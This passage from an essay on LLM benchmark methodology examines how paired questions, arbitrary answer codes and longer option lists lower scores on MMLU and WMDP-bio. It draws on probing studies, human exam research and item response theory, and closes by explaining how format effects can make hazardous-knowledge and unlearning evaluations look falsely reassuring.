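Park and colleagues tested only single questions. Comparing the same items alone and in pairs would be more informative. If a probe for the planet question did equally well in both formats while the model's replies got worse in pairs, the loss would come after recall. If the probe also did worse in pairs, recall would be the more likely cause. Any regularity the probe had learned from the dataset would help it in both formats, so its effect would largely cancel out. Researchers would have to train a separate probe for each format, because pairing might change how the model represents the answer.

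### One fact as a name, an adjective or a code

Option labels are arbitrary codes. In the planet item, 2 means Jupiter only because the prompt defines it that way. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, studied what happens inside three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters when the same fact must be given in different forms. A prompt names two countries, such as Kenya and China, and asks which continent one of them is in. The reply has to be a name ("Africa"), an adjective ("African") or a code ("dax"). The prompt defines the codes but never states which continent Kenya is in.

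Arbitrary codes caused mistakes even though the models could recall the continents. Each model received six sets of codes, and a set qualified for further tests only if the model answered every baseline question correctly. Seven of the 18 sets failed, but because a single error was enough to fail a set, this count doesn't show how often the codes caused mistakes.

Wei and colleagues averaged the hidden states for questions about each continent and used the differences between the averages to locate the continent information. Removing this component in later layers damaged the answers more than random changes of the same size did. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives that the model uses the information, because a probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. In a separate test on Qwen, the hidden states differed by the country in the question from the first layer, but removing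 that difference detectably affected the answer only from layer 28 of 36.

They then took the change from "Africa" to "Asia" measured on name questions and applied it to the other forms. On adjective questions, it moved all three models from "African" towards "Asian". On code questions, it worked for one of five qualifying sets in Qwen, none of four in Llama and neither of two in Gemma.

This suggests that producing an arbitrary label takes more than retrieving the fact, which fits the idea that decoding is a separate step. But Wei and colleagues made the change at or near the last layer of each model. By then, a model may already have turned "Africa" into "dax", so changing the continent would no longer affect the label. Applying the change at earlier layers would test this.

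Another of their results is a reason for caution about format-only controls. They gave the models a task that supplied the answers. For example, the prompt stated that Kenya has marker dax and China has marker fep, and the model had to return the marker for the first or second country. They measured the internal signal for this choice and tested whether it also mattered when models had to recall the countries' continents. It mattered consistently only for Qwen with adjectives. Selecting a supplied answer may therefore use a different process from selecting a recalled one, though the method could also have missed a shared signal.

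Recalling two facts together seems possible for small models. Wei and colleagues gave the base version of Qwen2.5-3B prompts that named two countries and asked for one capital. By altering the hidden state, they could get either capital from the same point in the computation on 60–77% of questions, so the model had often retrieved both. But the instruction-tuned models didn't pass the earlier stages of this test, and capitals are much easier to recall than facts about virology.

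### An experiment to separate the causes

A full experiment would use the same items in every condition: alone, in pairs, with added city names, and with the answers supplied. The supplied-answer version keeps the questions and options and adds the answer in words, so the model still has to find the label:

```
Answer both questions. Reply only with "ANSWER: " and a
two-digit number: first digit for question one, second
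digit for question two. Do not explain.
```

Which of these planets has the shortest day?
(The correct answer is Jupiter.)
0 - Mars
1 - Neptune
2 - Jupiter
3 - Venus

Which of these organs produces insulin?
(The correct answer is the pancreas.)
0 - Liver
1 - Pancreas
2 - Spleen
3 - Kidney
```

Researchers would run each condition once with written reasoning and once without, and report the per-question and joint scores each time. For items asked alone, they can calculate the joint score afterwards by matching each answer with the answer to its paired question. This score is a better baseline than p² because it accounts for errors that tend to occur together.

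These conditions can't distinguish a model that recalls less reliably when given two questions from one that has trouble combining recall with the format. Both would do well with supplied answers, and both might recover with written reasoning. Supplying one answer in the pair and scoring only the other would help distinguish them, because the format stays the same but the model has only one fact to recall.

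The table uses invented numbers for a model that scores 85% on items asked alone, with or without written reasoning. Each cell in the middle three columns gives the joint score followed by the per-question score. The last column gives the score on the question whose answer the prompt doesn't supply. The model replies directly except where the heading mentions reasoning.

| Cause of the drop | Pairs | Pairs, with reasoning | Both answers supplied | One answer supplied |
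| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond arithmetic | 72 / 85 | 72 / 85 | 100 / 100 | 85 |
| Decoding fails on 20% of pairs | 59 / 73 | 72 / 85 | 81 / 85 | 73 |
| Recall is less reliable with two questions | 59 / 77 | 72 / 85 | 100 / 100 | 85 |
| Combining recall with the format fails | 59 / 77 | 72 / 85 | 100 / 100 | 77 |
| The model had only memorised some items | 59 / 77 | 59 / 77 | 100 / 100 | 77 |

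Four of the five rows have the same joint score on pairs, but supplying both answers distinguishes a decoding failure from the others. Written reasoning doesn't help in the last row because the model had never learned those facts and had only matched the published wording. Using only items that the model also answers correctly without options would remove most such cases in advance.

Real results would be less clear-cut because several causes could act together. Combining might also get easier when the model has only one fact to recall, which would put the last column between 77 and 85. Written reasoning could also raise the score on items asked alone. If it raised that score from 85% to 88%, the expected joint score with reasoning would be 77%, and a paired score of 72% would no longer count as a full recovery.

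Longer lists also need a version that supplies the answer, and a shuffled four-option version to show the effect of order. Suppose the model scores 85% on the shuffled items and 78% after the researchers add six cities. If it finds the label of a supplied answer in only 91% of the ten-option lists, trouble with labels explains nearly the whole loss. That rate implies that the model matches the answer to its label in about 90% of the lists and guesses on the rest, which predicts a score of 77.5%. If it finds the supplied answer every time, the added cities must be interfering with its choice of answer.

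Running every condition on all 1,273 WMDP-bio items takes about 11,500 prompts per model, plus the shuffled items. Most of the prompts are short, and a script can generate them all from the existing questions.

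## Whether the harder benchmark still measures knowledge

Ivanov and Volkov combined both kinds of rewriting in Re-MMLU, a version of MMLU that pairs the questions and lengthens each answer list from four options to ten. To reduce computation, they ran their tests on tinyRe-MMLU, which applies the same changes to tinyMMLU, a 100-item subset meant to represent the whole benchmark. The paper doesn't say where the six added options came from. It calls the changes "general-purpose question encodings", which suggests that a script added obviously wrong answers, such as city names.

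Every model scored lower on tinyRe-MMLU than on MMLU. Smaller models scored below 10%, while larger ones came within 5 points of their MMLU-Pro scores on average. This similarity surprised Ivanov and Volkov, who wondered whether the effort of decoding Re-MMLU could replace the reasoning that MMLU-Pro requires. They present rewriting as a way to keep old benchmarks useful, since it took much less work than the expert effort behind MMLU-Pro and was about as hard for large models. They are more confident about adding options than about pairing, because the effect of pairing varied between models and shrank after fine-tuning.

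### The match with MMLU-Pro

The two tests give similar scores only for large models. In the pairing experiments, the four smaller models scored 29–55% on single MMLU-Pro questions. If these are the models that scored below 10% on tinyRe-MMLU, each model's scores on the two tests differ by at least 19 points. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o were only 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro but would then be more than 40 points apart on tinyRe-MMLU. Gaps this large for half the models would suggest that the two tests measure different abilities.

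Even for large models, the match is weak evidence, because their MMLU-Pro scores were close together. The four larger models in the pairing experiments scored about 57%, 57%, 59% and 66%. A meaningless test that gave every large model 60% would differ from these scores by 3.25 points on average, well within the 5 points that Ivanov and Volkov report.

The scores could also be close because of arithmetic. GPT-4o scored 84% on MMLU in the experiments by Sánchez Salido and colleagues. If ten-option lists lowered that score by a relative 9–13%, as city names did on WMDP-bio, GPT-4o would answer 73–76% of single questions correctly and have an expected joint score of 53–58%. Its MMLU-Pro score was 57%. This calculation assumes joint scoring and ignores any further loss from pairing, so it isn't a full explanation, but it comes close to the MMLU-Pro score without assuming that decoding and reasoning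 are interchangeable.

Joint scoring would also better explain the scores below 10%. With ten options per question, random guessing scores 10% on single questions but only 1% on pairs. If tinyRe-MMLU scored each question separately, the small models did worse than guessing, probably because the script rejected many of their replies.

Ivanov and Volkov suggest instead that small models face a capability barrier and can't decode the pairs. But the four smaller models scored 16–44% on paired MMLU-Pro questions, which are harder and also have ten options. If those were per-question scores, as seems likely, three of the four would have had joint scores of only about 3–4%. A change in scoring between the two experiments could therefore explain much of the apparent barrier.

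### Lower scores and better separation

A harder version of a saturated benchmark needs to distinguish the best models, and lower scores don't guarantee that. If tinyRe-MMLU uses each of its 100 items once, it has 50 pairs, and a joint score of 60% has a sampling error of about 7 points. Most differences between top models are smaller than that. The full Re-MMLU would have 7,021 pairs from MMLU's 14,042 test items, which would reduce the sampling error to about 0.6 points.

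Rewriting also preserves any mistakes in the answer key. If 5% of the items have a wrong key, a model that knows every correct answer scores 95% on single questions but about 90% on pairs under joint scoring.

Even real separation between models can be misleading. *Item discrimination*, a 1988 article on educational testing, warns that an item may separate strong and weak test-takers unusually well because it also depends on an unwanted ability that tends to accompany the intended one. Large models tend to know more facts and to handle odd formats better, so Re-MMLU could separate models mainly by how well they handle formats. The same caution applies to the claim in *REST* that grouped questions separate models better.

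### Should difficulty come from the format?

Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, argues that a benchmark should be difficult because of the knowledge or reasoning it requires, not because of its formulation or how researchers run it. His main example is ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions with a reputation for being hard. Many developers tested models on it by scoring each answer separately, without showing the model the list of options, as in the fill-in version of WMDP-bio.

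When Borchmann showed Llama 3.1 70B all the options together, its score rose from 64% to 93%. On OpenBookQA, another science benchmark, the score rose from 48% to 89%. Qwen 2.5 72B reached 96% on OpenBookQA with this method, above the human score of 92%. Researchers who saw only the lower scores could have concluded that models were far from mastering elementary science.

Some questions make little sense without the list of options. One asks which item "most likely has the greatest mass", with "puppy" as an option. A puppy is the right answer if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if one of them is a horse. Borchmann had GPT-4o classify the questions, and it put 31% of ARC Challenge in this category. These questions can't easily account for the whole 29-point gain. Even if Llama had guessed among four options on all of them before and then got every one right, it would have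 gained only about 23 points. The old method probably understated Llama's knowledge on other questions too.

The method also affected the ranking. When Borchmann had twelve models judge each ARC Challenge answer separately, Qwen 14B scored lowest, at 47.3%. When the same models saw all the options together, it scored 86.6% and came fifth, ahead of several models with four or more times as many parameters. Seeing the options can also help a model reach answers it couldn't produce without them, so the higher scores aren't pure measures of knowledge either. But by Borchmann's standard, Re-MMLU deliberately adds the kind of difficulty he wants to remove from ARC.

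Handling unusual formats is itself a useful ability. People ask chatbots two questions at once, and software that reads a model's reply may accept only answers in a strict code. A model that knows the answers but gets the format wrong is less useful in both cases.

This is a good reason to measure the ability, but not to call it knowledge. "Paired-answer accuracy" would be an accurate name for a Re-MMLU score. "Format robustness" would claim more than a single format can show, since some models' accuracy fell much more in one paired format than in the other. A test of format robustness should use several formats and count only questions that the model answers correctly in the ordinary format. Otherwise, a model that knows less will look less robust.

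Developers can also train this ability easily, as Ivanov and Volkov did with chemistry pairs. If Re-MMLU became popular, a developer could raise a model's score by training it on pairs, without teaching it any of the facts in MMLU. The benchmark might then quickly saturate again.

### Questions with combined answers in human exams

Exam researchers studied a similar format long before language models existed. Medical exams used to include many "type K" items, in which each option combines several statements. Here is an invented example:

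```
Which of these hormones does the pancreas produce?
1. Insulin
2. Glucagon
3. Cortisol

A. Only 1 and 2
B. Only 1 and 3
C. Only 2 and 3
D. All three
```

*A Comparison of the Quality of Selected Multiple-Choice Item Types* (Nyquist, 1981) examined type K items, which have an extra decoding step. Students judged four statements, then looked up a code for their answer, such as 2 if only the first and third were correct. Nyquist compared 124 pairs of items from medical school exams. Each pair contained one type K item and one ordinary item on the same topic from the same exam. The type K items were significantly harder, and they were also worse at separating strong students from weak ones.

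Haladyna (1990), in *Advances in Item Design*, surveyed the research and came to the same conclusion, adding that type K items take longer to write and answer. By then, the US National Board of Medical Examiners had stopped using them. Haladyna (2022), in *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning*, still advised teachers never to use the format.

In a type K item, partial knowledge can reveal the whole answer. In the example, a student who knows only that cortisol comes from the adrenal glands can reject B, C and D and get full credit without knowing anything about insulin or glucagon. Paired questions don't have this flaw, because in the combined-option format, knowing the answer to one question still leaves four possible answers to the other. The flaw may account for some of the poor discrimination of type K items, so paired questions won't necessarily discriminate poorly.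 Still, the research shows that a format can make a test harder without making it better at identifying who knows the material.

### How many options people need

Research on human exams gives little support for long answer lists. Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) quotes Michael Rodriguez, who recommended one right answer and two plausible distractors after a meta-analysis of 80 years of studies. Adding more options did little to improve the statistical quality of items or tests. According to Haladyna, fourth and fifth options usually fail to separate stronger students from weaker ones, or are so implausible that no student would choose them.

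*More Evidence in Favor of Three-Option Multiple-Choice Tests* (1993) reports that psychology students did better with three options than with four, even after correction for guessing. It suggests that the shorter items may have been more valid. But students took the two versions in different semesters, and only 57.6% of the questions were the same apart from the missing option, so differences in the students or in the other questions could also explain the result.

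These results concern people, who can easily dismiss an absurd option. Language models lost accuracy when the list included cities, so the advice about three options doesn't directly apply to them. But if absurd options don't help examiners measure what a student knows about biology, there's little reason to think the errors they cause in a model reveal much about what it knows.

### Harder but just as reliable

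Downing (2005), in *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students*, measured the effect of badly written items on exam results. He classified 100 of 219 items from four medical school exams as flawed, using 31 guidelines from *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002). The flaws included unfocused questions, negative wording and combined answers.

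Flawed items were no harder than standard ones on one exam, and 4, 7 and 15 percentage points harder on the other three. Of the 749 results, 646 were passes when scored on the standard items alone, and 575 were passes when scored on the flawed items alone.

The flaws had little effect on reliability, which is how consistently a test ranks the same people. A student who struggles with confusing wording will struggle with it throughout the exam, so the errors are systematic rather than random. Similarly, Re-MMLU could give very stable results from one run to the next while measuring something other than knowledge.

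Downing therefore also examined how closely the two kinds of items agreed. Random error weakens the correlation between any two sets of scores, and a standard formula corrects for this:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

On the first exam, the observed correlation was 0.58 and the reliabilities were 0.67 and 0.63, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.89. If both kinds of items had measured the same thing, it would have been close to 1. The corrected correlations for the other exams were 0.90, 0.77 and 1.00. Subtracting the square of each corrected correlation from 1 gives the share of variation that the two kinds of items don't have in common. It ranged from 0 to 41%, with a median of 20%.

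Downing attributes this share to the flaws, but the flawed and standard items asked different questions, so differences in content could explain some of it. A study of Re-MMLU could avoid this problem because every question also exists in its original form.

### Checks on the same models and questions

One way to compare two benchmarks is to check whether they rank models in the same order, which *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) calls benchmark agreement testing. Agreement is too easy to get with a mix of small and large models, since most of the large ones will rank at the top on almost any test. Dozens of models with similar MMLU scores would give a better test. If their Re-MMLU ranking followed their results on a format-only control, the rewriting would mostly measure decoding.

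Looking at individual questions would be more informative. If Re-MMLU is a finer measure of knowledge, the new errors should fall mainly on questions the model barely knows, such as those it answers correctly on only some attempts. If the errors are just as common on questions the model always answers correctly when they are asked alone, the format is the more likely cause. The test isn't perfect, because weakly learned facts may also be harder to report in an unusual format.

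Researchers could also remove the answer options and see whether the MMLU or Re-MMLU score better predicts models' free answers. In *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test*, medical students answered 71 questions in both formats, averaging 80% on multiple choice and 65% on short answers. Question difficulty in the two formats had a correlation of 0.64, so the change of format affected some questions much more than others. If Re-MMLU measures knowledge that MMLU misses, the two scores together should predict a model's free answers better than the MMLU score alone.

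### Statistical models with a format factor

Item response theory, a standard method in educational testing, can combine these checks. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each item from the whole table of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applied the theory to 114 models and 20,986 items, including GPQA Diamond, to check the quality of the benchmarks.

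An analysis that gives each model a single ability score can't distinguish knowledge from skill with the test format. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), allows for several abilities. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 models on 16 benchmarks without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. Two main factors emerged, which Ai2 interprets as safety and general reasoning. Scores on MMLU-Pro correlated with the reasoning factor at 0.97, and scores on GPQA at 0.81.

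These correlations don't show that MMLU-Pro measures reasoning rather than knowledge, since a model that is better at one is usually better at the other. Ai2 points out that the factors also depend on the choice of benchmarks. A factor for question format could hardly emerge from data in which each question appears in only one format.

To look for one, researchers would need results for the same questions alone and in pairs, along with a format-only control. They could then estimate two abilities for each model, one for knowledge and one for format:

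P(right answer in a pair) = P(decodes the format) × P(knows the answer)

Each probability on the right would have its own ability and difficulty. Questions asked alone would mostly determine the knowledge ability, and the format-only control would determine the format ability. The probabilities should be multiplied because skill with two-digit replies can't replace a missing fact. Many statistical models with several abilities add them instead, which lets a surplus of one make up for a lack of another. If the paired scores were still lower than the product predicts, the language model probably has trouble combining recall with the format, or recalls less reliably when it has two questions to answer. Accounting for lucky guesses would require another term.

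Wrong answers contain useful information too. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, used the probabilities that 189 models gave to each option in 31,554 items. Their starting point is an older method in which the probability of choosing option k is proportional to

e^(a_k·θ + c_k)

Here c_k is the option's general appeal, and a_k is how that appeal changes with ability. Models of moderate ability might choose a tempting wrong option, while weaker and stronger models choose something else. Fei and colleagues added terms for how confidently each model chooses, which answer positions it tends to pick, and which options it picks when a question is too hard for it.

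The full method correctly predicted whether a model would get an unseen item right 84.0% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the best method that used only whether each answer was right or wrong. Across 48 models, its ability estimates had a rank correlation of 0.92 with Arena, a ranking based on people's preferences between chatbot replies, compared with 0.87 for raw accuracy. The higher correlation is some evidence that the estimates are useful outside multiple-choice tests, but people may prefer a reply for many reasons besides the knowledge in it.

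A method of this kind could show why accuracy fell on the lists with city names. Researchers could fix each model's ability at its estimate from the four-option lists and let only the position and fallback terms change. If this reproduced the lower scores, changes in those terms could explain the drop without assuming that the models had less knowledge.

Two-digit replies are harder to analyse this way. Fei and colleagues read the probabilities at the first token of the answer, but some models write "21" as one token and others as two. Some companies also reveal only the 20 most likely tokens, while a pair of ten-option questions has 100 possible replies. The published method estimates only one ability, so it would also have to estimate a separate ability to follow the format.

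### When a low score is reassuring

Mistaking a format problem for missing knowledge makes a model look less capable than it is. On a test of hazardous knowledge, this also makes the model look safer than it is, because a low score seems to show that it can't help a malicious user.

GPT-4o mini scored 73% on single WMDP-bio questions and 50% on pairs. If both are per-question scores, its chance-corrected accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.33. Someone who saw only the paired result might conclude that the model had about half as much dangerous knowledge as it showed on single questions. After training on chemistry pairs, its paired score would have been about 56%, assuming its score on single questions stayed the same. Someone with access to fine-tuning could therefore close part of the gap between the two scores without teaching the model any biology.

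Some evaluations invert WMDP scores. Ai2 counts refusing or failing to provide the dangerous knowledge as the desired response, and found that the resulting scores correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning and had no significant correlation with safety. Under this kind of scoring, pairing the questions would raise GPT-4o mini's score from 27% to 50%, which would look like a gain in safety even though only the format had changed.

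Neither the original nor the fill-in score on WMDP-bio is automatically right. Evaluators should give more weight to the format in which the model shows the most knowledge, after allowing for guesses and clues, because a malicious user would ask in whatever way works best.

Even in an awkward format, getting both answers right in many pairs is strong evidence of knowledge, because random guesses rarely succeed on both. A low score is harder to interpret, since the model may lack the knowledge or may have trouble with the format. Developers who try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model should therefore test the original model in the same format. If the original also scores near chance, a low score for the altered model is no evidence that the removal worked.
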